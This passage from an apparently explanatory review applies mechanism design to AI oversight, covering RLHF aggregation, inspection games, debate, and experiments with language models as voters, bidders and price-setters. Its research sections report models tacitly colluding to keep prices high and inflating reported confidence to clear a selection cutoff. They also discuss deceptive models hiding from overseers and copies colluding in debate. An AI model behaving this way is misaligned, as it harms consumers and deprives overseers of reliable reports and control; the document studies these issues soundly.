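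Their alternative is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median across raters for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, it then chooses the behaviour that would do best under the least favourable medians consistent with the data. A rater can still gain by lying, but the limit on her gain is proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

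The guarantee assumes that the model can vary each feature independently. That may be unrealistic for the qualities developers care about most. *Aggregation* points out that a very helpful answer may unavoidably carry some risk of harm.

Another option is to have the model answer randomly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule under which raters vote on every choice the model will face, and the model picks each option with a probability equal to that option's share of the vote. On average, this has the same effect as the random dictatorship described earlier, so nobody gains by lying. The paper proves that one trained model can reproduce this effect, at least to a close approximation, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each rater.

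Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary RLHF comes close to this strategyproof rule when raters choose without random error and the training prompts resemble those the model will face later. This differs from the Borda result because of how the developer uses the scores. In their analysis, the model's answers still reflect how the raters split. If the developer instead trains the model hard towards the highest-scoring answer, a small change in the scores can change most of what it says, and raters can again gain by burying a rival answer.

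Random answers can waste a lot of value. If nine raters think X is worth $1 more than Y, and a tenth thinks Y is worth $100 more than X, the model picks Y only 10% of the time, so a coin toss would serve the group better. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far such rules can fall short of the best outcome. But the loss was limited on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because disagreements this lopsided did not arise. Their results assume that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

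For factual questions, a simpler defence is to trust accurate raters more. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider a navigation service that asks drivers about congestion and later compares their reports with data from road sensors. They prove that drivers report truthfully under a particular rule for adjusting their influence according to their accuracy. Over time, the service also does almost as well on average as if it had relied on the most accurate driver from the start, which taking the median doesn't achieve. However, no sensor can establish which of two answers to a moral question is better. *Users as Annotators* (2025) replaces the sensor with pairs of answers from two models, one of which the developer knows to be better. A rater's choices on these pairs show how careful and skilled she is, though perhaps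 not how honest she is about contested questions.

All these methods assume that raters have true preferences to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often make up an opinion on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Strategic rating may well be a smaller problem. Hao and Duan cite evidence that online workers lie about their qualifications to get better-paid tasks, but that is a different motive from wanting to steer a model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that raters will act strategically once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but most raters probably don't understand this.

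### Inspecting an agent's work

Economists describe the second problem as one between a principal, who wants some work done, and an agent, who does it and knows things about it that the principal can't see. Suppose the agent gains g by cheating. The principal detects cheating with probability p, in which case the agent loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pF and honesty is worth 0, so honesty pays when

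p ≥ g/(g + F).

If cheating gains an agent 10 and the penalty is 90, the principal has to catch at least 10% of cheating to deter it. With no penalty, she would have to catch all of it. With a penalty of 990, catching 1% is enough.

Even if the agent knows this formula and all the numbers in it, it still does best by being honest. The principal only has to keep secret which pieces of work she will check, and she can do that by choosing them at random.

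The probability of detection depends on how much she checks and how good her checks are. If a check catches cheating 40% of the time, checking a quarter of the work gives the required 10%. If a check catches it only 5% of the time, she can't reach 10% even by checking everything, and would have to raise the penalty to at least 190. People who oversee an AI more capable than themselves may be in this position. Hubinger thinks a deceptive model might be able to hide its deception even from a stronger overseer. He suggests checking often enough during training to catch deception as it first appears, or verifying some simpler property that rules deception out.

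Heavy penalties hurt honest agents when the inspector makes mistakes. If she wrongly accuses an honest agent 5% of the time, a penalty of 90 lowers that agent's expected payoff by 4.5. Honesty is then less attractive, so the required detection rate rises from 10% to 14.5%. The agent might also refuse the work or do it much too cautiously.

The inspector has incentives too. Suppose a check costs her 1 and always finds cheating, while undetected cheating costs her 20. If the agent never cheated, the inspector would stop checking to save money, and then the agent would gain by cheating. In the only equilibrium, she checks 10% of the time, which leaves the agent indifferent between cheating and complying. The agent cheats 5% of the time (1/20), which leaves her indifferent between checking and not checking. If the penalty rises to 990, she cuts her checks to 1% and the agent still cheats 5% of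 the time. To stop the cheating, she has to commit in advance to checking slightly more often than the formula requires, even though she expects to find nothing.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

An inspector might also lie about what she finds. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so the auditor had a reason to report good news. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's environmental regulator, that tested an alternative.

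About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulate emissions, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the heaviest polluters cut the most. Auditors who worked under both systems also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

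The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show exactly how much each one contributed. It is also evidence about people, not AI systems that review other AI systems. But it is directly relevant to a developer that chooses and pays its own model's evaluators, because that arrangement has the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system.

### Tasks that are harder to measure

Even an honest inspector can measure some parts of a job better than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. For example, an agent might have ten hours to divide between writing a report and checking it for errors, with no preference between the two. The principal can see how polished the report is but not how carefully the agent checked it. If the report's value to her is the hours spent writing multiplied by the hours spent checking, the best split is five hours each,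 for a value of 25. If she pays for polish, the agent spends all ten hours writing and the report is worth nothing. If she pays a flat fee, the agent has no reason to neglect the checking and may do a reasonable amount of both.

A strong incentive can therefore be worse than none. Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include weakening the rewards for tasks that are easy to measure and giving the hard-to-measure tasks to a different agent.

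RLHF has the same problem if raters can judge an answer's fluency more easily than its accuracy. A flat fee wouldn't work here, since a model can't learn from a reward that never changes. But developers can weaken the incentive. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the standard training objective penalises moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour, which limits how much the model will change to earn a higher score. The penalty helps only if the earlier behaviour was reasonably good on the things raters can't measure.

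### Advisers with a bias

Much oversight consists of asking a system what it has found and deciding what to do based on its answer. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from an adviser whose goals differ from hers, when the adviser's statements carry no reward or penalty in themselves and she can't check them.

Suppose the right budget for a project is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1 million. A manager wants to spend exactly the right amount. Her AI adviser knows the figure but wants her to spend $100,000 more. For each of them, the harm grows with the square of the gap between what she spends and what they want her to spend.

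If the manager believed the adviser's figures, the adviser would add $100,000 to them. If she subtracted $100,000 to compensate, it would add $200,000. Precise reports are therefore useless, but the adviser can credibly tell her whether the right figure is above or below $300,000. She then spends the midpoint of the range, which is $650,000 if the adviser says "above" and $150,000 if it says "below". If the right figure is exactly $300,000, the adviser wants her to spend $400,000, which is equally far from both amounts. It prefers $150,000 when the right figure is lower than $300,000 and $650,000 when it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

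The manager can't learn more than this in any equilibrium. With a bias of $10,000, the adviser could distinguish up to seven ranges. With a bias of $250,000 or more, it could tell her nothing useful. She can fix this by reducing the bias or finding a way to check the answer, but not by asking for more detail. The calculation assumes that she knows how large the bias is, which someone overseeing an AI system usually doesn't.

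### Paying for honest reports

If the principal eventually learns whether a claim is true, she can reward accuracy. Let q be the probability an adviser assigns to the claim and r the probability it reports. The principal later imposes a penalty of (r − 1)² if the claim is true and r² if it is false. The adviser's expected penalty is (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when it reports honestly, with r equal to q. This penalty is called the Brier score, and scoring rules that make honest reporting the best strategy are called proper.

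A proper scoring rule can fail if the report also affects something else the adviser wants. Suppose the principal uses only answers whose reported confidence is at least 0.8, and the adviser's true confidence is 0.7. Reporting 0.8 raises the expected penalty by only 0.01, so the adviser will exaggerate if having the answer used is worth more to it than that.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with language models. The researchers fixed each model's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it to report its confidence again under different payoff rules. When the payoff depended only on being selected, the models raised their reported confidence by 0.218 on average compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible ones crossed the cutoff. With a Brier penalty added, the average increase fell to 0.070, but 51.6%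 still crossed.

Removing the cutoff can help. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) examines how to score the sources that a language model summarises. If a source's chance of inclusion rises linearly with its score, telling the truth is its best strategy whatever the other sources do. With a hard cutoff, the guarantee covers only lies that change a substantial share of the source's claims.

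Sometimes nobody will ever learn the truth, as when two reviewers judge an answer that is too hard to verify. Peer prediction pays each reviewer according to how her report compares with the other's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses this method as a way to get honest feedback for RLHF.

Paying both reviewers if they agree doesn't always reward honesty. Suppose 5% of answers contain a flaw, and each reviewer independently judges correctly 90% of the time. If one reviewer sees a flaw, the chance that the other also sees one is only about 36% by Bayes' rule, because flaws are rare and the first reviewer may be wrong. A reviewer who sees a flaw is therefore more likely to be paid if she says that the answer is fine.

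Nolan Miller and colleagues solved this in 2005 by turning each report into a prediction about the other reviewer's report. If a reviewer reports a flaw, the scheme records a 36% prediction that the other reviewer will report one too. If she reports no flaw, it records about 10%. It then scores the prediction against the other reviewer's actual report, using a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. A reviewer who saw a flaw believes the probability is 36%, so reporting honestly gives her the lowest expected penalty.

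The designer has to know how common flaws are and how accurate the reviewers are. Dražen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, doesn't require that knowledge. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.

Peer prediction can also have less useful equilibria. If both reviewers in the example always report no flaw, each receives a penalty of about 0.01, compared with an average of 0.11 when both are honest. Reviewers that are copies of one model might easily settle into this pattern. They would probably also make the same mistakes, violating the assumption that they judge independently. A designer can reduce both problems by using different kinds of reviewers and including some answers whose quality she already knows.

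### Debate as a game

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. The system that convinces the judge wins and the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

An addition problem shows why this might favour the truth. Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to a certain total, and Bob says she is wrong. The judge has time to look up only one number. She asks Alice for the totals of the two halves of the list, which must add up to Alice's original total. If that total is false, at least one of the new totals is false too, and Bob points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after ten rounds only one number is left for the judge to look up. Bob wins if Alice lied at the start, and Alice wins if she told the truth, so a skilled player does best to defend the correct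 total.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases an argument for an AI system's safety on this kind of training. The argument requires that the debate rules make honesty the equilibrium strategy for both sides, that systems with realistic computing power can reach that equilibrium, and that training brings them close to it.

The addition example is easy because Bob can always work out which half is wrong. In a long argument about science or software, both sides may be fairly sure there is a mistake but unable to find it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Under the older debate rules, a debater who can't identify a flaw in an opponent's argument loses the point, even if the argument is flawed.

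*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules so that nobody has to find the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability, which the prover can challenge as wrong. If the estimator can tell only that one of a hundred claims is probably false, it can lower all of its estimates slightly. A prover that can't locate the mistake either will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

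The paper proves two guarantees. An honest prover can always win if it can divide its claim into solvable parts in a stable way, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument isn't stable, with computing power similar to the prover's. However, the judge will also reject some true claims, because under these rules it can't distinguish a true claim with an unstable argument from a false one. How serious this is depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which the theorems don't establish.

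Debate also needs a judge who can reliably settle the small question at the end, and debaters that truly compete. Two copies of one model that share a goal outside the game would have reason to collude, like members of a bidding ring.

### How an AI differs from the agent in the theory

An employee avoids penalties because she cares about her income and reputation. It isn't clear what would deter an AI system in the same way. Its developer can retrain it, restrict it or shut it down, but the threat deters only a system that wants to avoid these things and expects them to happen. Such a system would also have a reason to resist correction, so developers may not want to create one just to make penalties effective.

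The inspection condition can hold during training even if the model doesn't care about anything, because training makes behaviour more common when it earns more reward than the alternatives. Suppose undetected cheating earns 10 more than honesty, and detected cheating earns 90 less. Training will then tend to reinforce cheating if the chance of detection is below 10%, and discourage it above that. Unlike an employer, who can't collect more than an employee owns, the developer can set the penalty as high as she likes. But the model might learn to be honest only in the kinds of task where the developer usually detects cheating.

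Principal–agent theory also assumes that the principal has a reasonable idea of what the agent wants. An employer can estimate how much an employee could steal, but a developer can't easily put a value on a goal that a model acquired by accident during training. If she sets her checks for a gain of 10 and the true gain is 1,000, she needs a detection rate of 92%, not 10%. Designers can cope with uncertainty about an agent's type if they can list the possibilities, as the city did with its supplier's two possible costs, but nobody has such a list for AI systems. Further training may also change the model's goals, whereas the standard theory treats the agent's preferences as fixed.

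Some differences help the overseer. She can run a model on the same task many times, which no employer can do with a person, and what she learns about one copy usually applies to the others. If a model cheats in 1% of tasks, a random sample of 300 tasks will include at least one case of cheating 95% of the time. That figure assumes the model behaves the same whether or not someone is checking, and it is useful only if the reviewer can recognise cheating.

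## How language models behave in elections and auctions

Researchers have begun to use large language models as voters, bidders and sellers in experiments. These experiments can support three conclusions that are easy to confuse: that a model can work out the most profitable false report, that it submits this report when instructed to win, and that it does so without such an instruction.

In the Borda election from earlier, Voter 1 truly ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and can elect A by reporting A, C, D, B. A model that finds this ballot in a mathematics exercise can manipulate the election. If it casts the ballot because its prompt says to get A elected, it is also following an instruction. The same ballot would suggest that the model exploits rules on its own initiative, which would worry an overseer most, only if the prompt gave the ranking and simply asked for a vote.

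### A voting test without results

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test so far, a June 2026 benchmark in which a language model acts as one of five voters in an election with three, four or five candidates. The model's prompt contains the voting rule, the tie-breaking order, the voter's true ranking and the other four ballots. A separate program tries every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, to find out whether any false ballot would get the voter a better result than an honest one, and which false ballots would get the best result.

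The benchmark has 600 elections, 120 for each of five rules: plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's method. In exactly half of them, a voter can get a better outcome by casting a false ballot. The researchers drew random rankings until they had equal numbers of elections with and without an opportunity to manipulate, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often these opportunities arise.

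Each election comes with four versions of the prompt:

- The sincere version tells the model to vote according to its true preferences.
- The strategic version says that any valid ballot is allowed and that the goal is the best possible winner by the true ranking.
- The expert version sets the same goal and tells the model that it is an expert in computational social choice.
- The civic version says that honest voting is important, then asks for a ballot.

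With four models, this design would produce 9,600 answers. But the paper reports only the scores of simple policies for comparison, and nobody appears to have published model results as of early October 2026. In 22% of the elections where lying can help, a voter who picks a valid ballot at random gets a better winner than by voting honestly, so a model that succeeded at that rate would have shown no skill.

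The random voter's success rate ranges from 30% under instant runoff to 13% under Borda. These figures measure the share of ballots that work, not how hard it is to find one. Borda was still one of the easiest rules to exploit for the small networks that Holliday and colleagues trained. Random lies also do the voter a lot of harm. In elections where lying can help, a perfect manipulator gets a winner 1.26 places higher in her own ranking on average, while a random voter gains only 0.05 places.

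The benchmark also counts "false manipulation", which is any departure from the honest ballot when no lie could get the voter a better result. Under plurality only first places matter, so swapping the second and third choices can't affect the result, but the benchmark still counts it as an attempt to manipulate. A model with a high rate might therefore be careless about the lower places on its ballot and have no tendency to cheat. The random voter's rate of 93% is the average share of ballots that differ from the honest one.

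Two of the four prompts tell the model to get the best winner and the other two encourage honesty, so the benchmark is better suited to measuring ability and obedience than initiative. The civic prompt comes closest to testing initiative, because a model that lied under it would be ignoring a reminder that honesty matters. But a model that voted honestly under it might only be following that reminder.

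Other research has compared language-model voters with people. *LLM Voting* (2024) did so in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which public projects to fund. The models differed from people in how many projects they approved, how consistent they were across voting methods and how much self-interest their votes showed. According to Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, the order of the options and the persona in the prompt also affected the models' votes. These findings are reasons not to substitute models for human voters, but they aren't evidence of manipulation. To identify a false ballot, researchers need to know the voter's true preferences, and a model whose vote changes with the order of the options may not have stable preferences.

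### Bids in first-price and second-price auctions

Auction experiments avoid this problem because the researchers assign each bidder a value for the item. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; revised September 2026) tested five models this way. Three bidders, all run by the same model, competed in each auction. The prompt told every bidder that its top priority was to maximise its expected profit, so the results reflect the models' ability to pursue that goal and their obedience to the instruction.

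In the main comparison, bidders' values were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 49. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value in a first-price auction and the full value in a second-price auction. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. Shah and colleagues estimated the human figures from published summaries of earlier experiments, so those figures are approximate.

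| Bidder | First-price error | Second-price error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 27.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | 24.1% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 27.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 38.2% | 54.9% |
| GPT-5 mini (OpenAI) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 mini, from August 2025, is the only one of the five models that reasons at length before it answers. It bid below its value by almost exactly the right amount when doing so was profitable, and bid its true value otherwise. This is good evidence that a model can produce the best misreport when instructed to make money.

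When bidders' values were independent and evenly spread, GPT-5 mini may have remembered the answer rather than worked it out, because this is the standard textbook case and the formula is well known: in a first-price auction with n bidders, each bids (n − 1)/n of their value. The model did much worse in auctions where the item was worth the same to everyone and each bidder had only a rough private estimate of its worth. The highest bidder in these auctions tends to be someone whose estimate is too high, so a careful bidder has to allow for this when choosing a bid. GPT-5 mini's average error was 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules, though each figure comes from only 30 bids.

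When GPT-4o made mistakes, it usually bid too much in first-price auctions and too little in second-price auctions. A bidder who bids a similar percentage below its value in both formats would make the same mistakes.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had models write a short plan before each bid. GPT-4o wrote that it would bid below its value in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. Its bids averaged between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules. With three bidders, the equilibrium bids are 67%, 100% and 200% of value respectively. GPT-4o was following a rule of thumb that took little account of the payment rule.

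GPT-4o changed when it bid depending on how the auction ended. Shah and colleagues ran auctions modelled on eBay, where a bid just before a fixed deadline leaves rivals no time to respond. With a fixed deadline, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period, compared with 7% when a late bid extended the auction. People on real auction sites also bid later when the deadline is fixed.

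### Lies that gain nothing

Underbidding in a second-price auction is a false report that can't benefit the bidder. In a September 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues studied such mistakes in four older models, again with three bidders and values of up to $49. The table shows how far, on average, bids fell below the bidder's value in sealed second-price auctions and in ascending auctions with the same payment rule.

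| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

People usually make the opposite mistake and bid too much in sealed second-price auctions. But all four models, like the people in Li's experiments, did better when they only had to decide whether to stay in as the price rose.

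The same models also misreported in a school match with four students and four schools. The match used deferred acceptance, the strategyproof procedure that Boston adopted, so an honest ranking was always a student's best choice. On average, the models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Briefly explaining that a rejected application goes to the next school cut the error rate to 0.2%. Asking the models to consider what other students expected them to do raised the rate to 9.1%.

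Inviting the models to think strategically led them into more mistakes, since they had nothing to gain from the false rankings counted in the last figure. A count of false rankings alone could therefore be misread as evidence of better manipulation. Similarly, asking a bidder in the auctions to predict the others' behaviour raised the average error from $3.16 to $3.93, whereas setting out the possible outcomes of a bid reduced the error from $3.20 to $1.29.

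Zhu and colleagues also tested four newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description of the second-price auction, their bids differed from their values by only $0.03 on average. A formal argument that honest bidding is a dominant strategy was the main content of 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2% for any of the older models.

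Claude Sonnet 5 bid exactly its value in one auction, but when the researchers described the same auction in different words, its average error was $8.70. The new description said that the other bids set a "price to win", which the winner pays. In 145 plans, mostly under the new description, the model derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction and bid two-thirds of its value.

That formula would produce an error of roughly this size, because a third of the average value of $24.50 is about $8.17. The formula was correct for a different auction, so in this reference's terms the model had the right procedure but got a case fact wrong. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini bid correctly under both descriptions.

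### Sellers that keep prices high

Companies have started to use generative AI to set prices, among them the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such systems would compete. Two firms each had a language model choose their price in 300 successive periods. Leaving aside a change of currency units between runs, firm i's sales at prices p₁ and p₂ were

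qᵢ = 100 × e^((2 − pᵢ)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

and its profit was (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ, because each unit cost 1 to supply.

If the firms met only once, both would charge 1.47 in equilibrium and earn about 22 each. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. At that price, though, either firm could earn more by undercutting the other. A firm that cut its price to 1.65 would earn about 41 in that period and leave its rival with about 20. But if the rival retaliated, a single period with both firms back at 1.47 would cost the first firm more than it had gained.

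The models didn't have the formula, but they received past prices, their own sales and profits, and notes they had written in earlier periods. Their prompt instructed them to maximise the firm's long-run profit. It didn't suggest that they cooperate or reveal that the rival was also an AI. They could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues ran the experiment with GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024, 21 times with each of two prompts. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. One prompt mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods. The other prompt instead repeated the importance of profit, and it led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

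In February 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using the prompt that stressed profit. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79 and the median was 1.72, so a much more capable model still kept prices well above 1.47. Average profit was 27.2, a little less than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

High prices alone don't prove that the models were avoiding competition on purpose, because the models might have failed to find the competitive price. Fish and colleagues therefore read GPT-4's notes, which sometimes included warnings against starting a price war, and more often did so under the prompt that led to higher prices. The researchers then reset the simulation to an early period and replaced a model's plans with one of these warnings. The model set substantially higher prices than before, so the warnings did influence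 its behaviour. The models also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by lowering their own prices for several periods, as the theory of collusion predicts.

Another test provides only fairly weak evidence against that theory. A firm that cares less about the future should be more willing to undercut, yet telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is preferable to later profit left the average price almost unchanged, at 1.685. But GPT-4 wasn't told how strong this preference should be. If a cut to 1.65 ended cooperation for good, it would be worthwhile only for a firm that valued each period's profit at less than about 39% of the previous period's. A firm with a mild preference for early profit would therefore have no reason to undercut.

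In March 2024, Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in repeated first-price auctions. Two GPT-4 bidders had the same value for the item, so in a single auction both should bid that value in full and make no profit. The bidders were given prompts that differed by one sentence. When that sentence said that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of the item's value, resembling the result of a bidding ring. When it said that higher bids win more often, profit averaged 0.6%, close to full competition.

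In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), the models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between themselves. The spectrum bidders who signalled with the last digits of their bids were trying to arrange a similar division.

### The effect of instructions

Collusion between these agents depends on which agents are playing and what their operators tell them. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (March 2026) includes tests with GPT-5 mini. Two patient agents, which give weight to future profits, kept prices above the competitive level. Pairing different kinds of agent weakened this effect, but a difference in model size alone did little to prevent collusion.

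An explicit instruction against collusion had a much larger effect. Prices between two patient agents fell to about 1.04, far below the competitive price of about 1.47 and just above the cost of 1, so the agents gave up nearly all their profit. In one configuration that involved agents with little data, prices were only 2% below the competitive level. A regulator might welcome such an instruction, but a firm that wants profit has a reason to leave it out or weaken it.

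The pricing experiments come closest to showing unprompted exploitation. Fish and colleagues gave the models the goal of long-run profit, and the models pursued it in a harmful way that nobody had suggested. This matters in practice because most firms would give a pricing system that goal. But these experiments don't show that a model would manipulate an institution when its instructions give it no stake in the result. To test that, researchers could give a model a voter's ranking, ask it to vote without mentioning honesty or winning, and see whether it lies about the ranking only when lying would get the voter a better result.

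None of the results above come from the strongest models available in October 2026. Even *Who Leads and Who Collects*, an experiment from that month that puts models from four providers in one market, uses small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, with reasoning at the lowest setting each provider offers.

### Models trained on general text

All the models in these experiments learned from general text, which would normally include auction textbooks, business advice and accounts of how people bid. A model that bids correctly in a first-price auction could therefore have derived the bid or remembered a formula, and a model that warns about price wars could be drawing on economic theory or a management guide. Fish and colleagues say it is still unknown what in the training made their models avoid price wars, because nobody can yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents.

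Later training on human ratings could also affect how well a model follows an instruction to win and how willing it is to lie. Zhu and colleagues caution that the formal proofs in the newer models' plans don't show what kind of training produced them. No experiment here compared two models that differed only in whether they had been trained on mathematics, so none can isolate the effect of that training.

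## Whether learning a theory changes what a model does

Reading about a way to game an institution could make a language model more able to do it, more inclined to do it, both, or neither. Researchers have tested for these effects mainly by fine-tuning models, which means training them further on chosen texts or tasks, and then observing how their behaviour changes.

### Acting on a description

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with its own habit. One, Pangolin, answers every question in German. They fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of a chatbot following them. They then asked it to answer questions as Pangolin. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German, so the model could succeed only by using what it had read during training. Researchers call this out-of-context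 reasoning.

When the training set contained 300 identical copies of each description, the model followed the right habit at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for a model that hadn't seen the descriptions. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise. When they replaced the copies with 300 rewordings, the success rate rose to 17%. The task was harder when the model had to combine two documents, one stating that a company called Latent made Pangolin and another that Pangolin speaks German, and the best model succeeded 9% of the time. Even small models could learn to recite the descriptions, but acting on them was harder.

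These were weak models by current standards, and they had to answer without first reasoning in writing. A newer model can recall a rule and then apply it step by step, as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did when they wrote out dominance arguments before bidding.

A habit like speaking German is also much simpler than an algorithm for finding a false ballot. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a procedure just by reading it. One experiment used 200 invented computer functions that turn one whole number into another. The model saw the code for all of them, but worked examples for only half. The researchers then asked it for the output of a function from the other half, giving the function's name but not its code.

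Besides reading the programs, the model needed worked examples for the first half of them to learn how a program's text relates to its results. It could then run many of the other programs from memory, though less reliably than with the code in front of it. With this training, one program could teach the model as much as 100 worked examples. The model learned better from code than from the same procedure described in ordinary English.

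Mathematics textbooks state many algorithms and work through examples of some of them, so a mathematics corpus would probably provide this combination without anyone intending it. A model that had learned how algorithms work from such textbooks might be able to run the greedy algorithm for manipulating elections after reading only its three steps.

Earlier reading can also speed up later learning. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), one model first read that a fictional chatbot called Axolotl replies with words that begin with vowels. The researchers then trained it and a control model, in seven rounds, to reply in that way. Half of the first model's words began with vowels after four rounds, a level the control model took all seven rounds to reach.

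Models can work out facts that no training document states. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but none of the documents identified it. The model did consistently better than chance when asked which country the city was in or what people ate there. In another task, models trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could often write down its definition, although they never learned some of the functions. By the same kind of inference, a model might learn an auction's payment rule from thousands of records of bids and payments, and so pick up a case fact that the organiser never published.

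### Whether mathematical skill carries over

Gaming an institution also takes general skills, such as planning several steps ahead. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, looked at more than 20 reasoning-tuned models that did well in mathematics. Some had also improved at other tasks while others had got worse, and the training method was the best predictor of which happened.

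To test this directly, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct. The table shows average scores on four tests of each kind.

| Tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
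|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, medicine, code, planning) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Other tasks (such as conversation and following instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 in place of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

One planning test accounts for most of the improvement in other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7 on it, and both trained models scored above 65. Without that test, supervised fine-tuning raised the average only from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2.

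Huan and colleagues' explanation is that supervised fine-tuning changes more of the model than it needs to, because the model has to imitate all of another model's word choices, including those that don't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning strengthens solutions the model could already write, so it can leave the rest of the model mostly intact. In support of this, they found that reinforcement learning changed the model's word probabilities much less than supervised fine-tuning did, and that many of the words it affected were logical ones such as "but" and "so". Their measure of how far the model's internal representations moved is less convincing evidence. On tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was almost as large after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after supervised fine-tuning (38.2), even though the two models' scores differed most on those tasks.

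Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems probably helped Qwen3-14B-Base use what it had already learned about conversation, rather than teaching it to converse. Its earlier training included a huge amount of general text, and the mathematics problems contained little information about conversation. A STEM AI trained without general text would lack that knowledge, so we can't infer from these results how widely its skills would spread.

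### Training on economics problems

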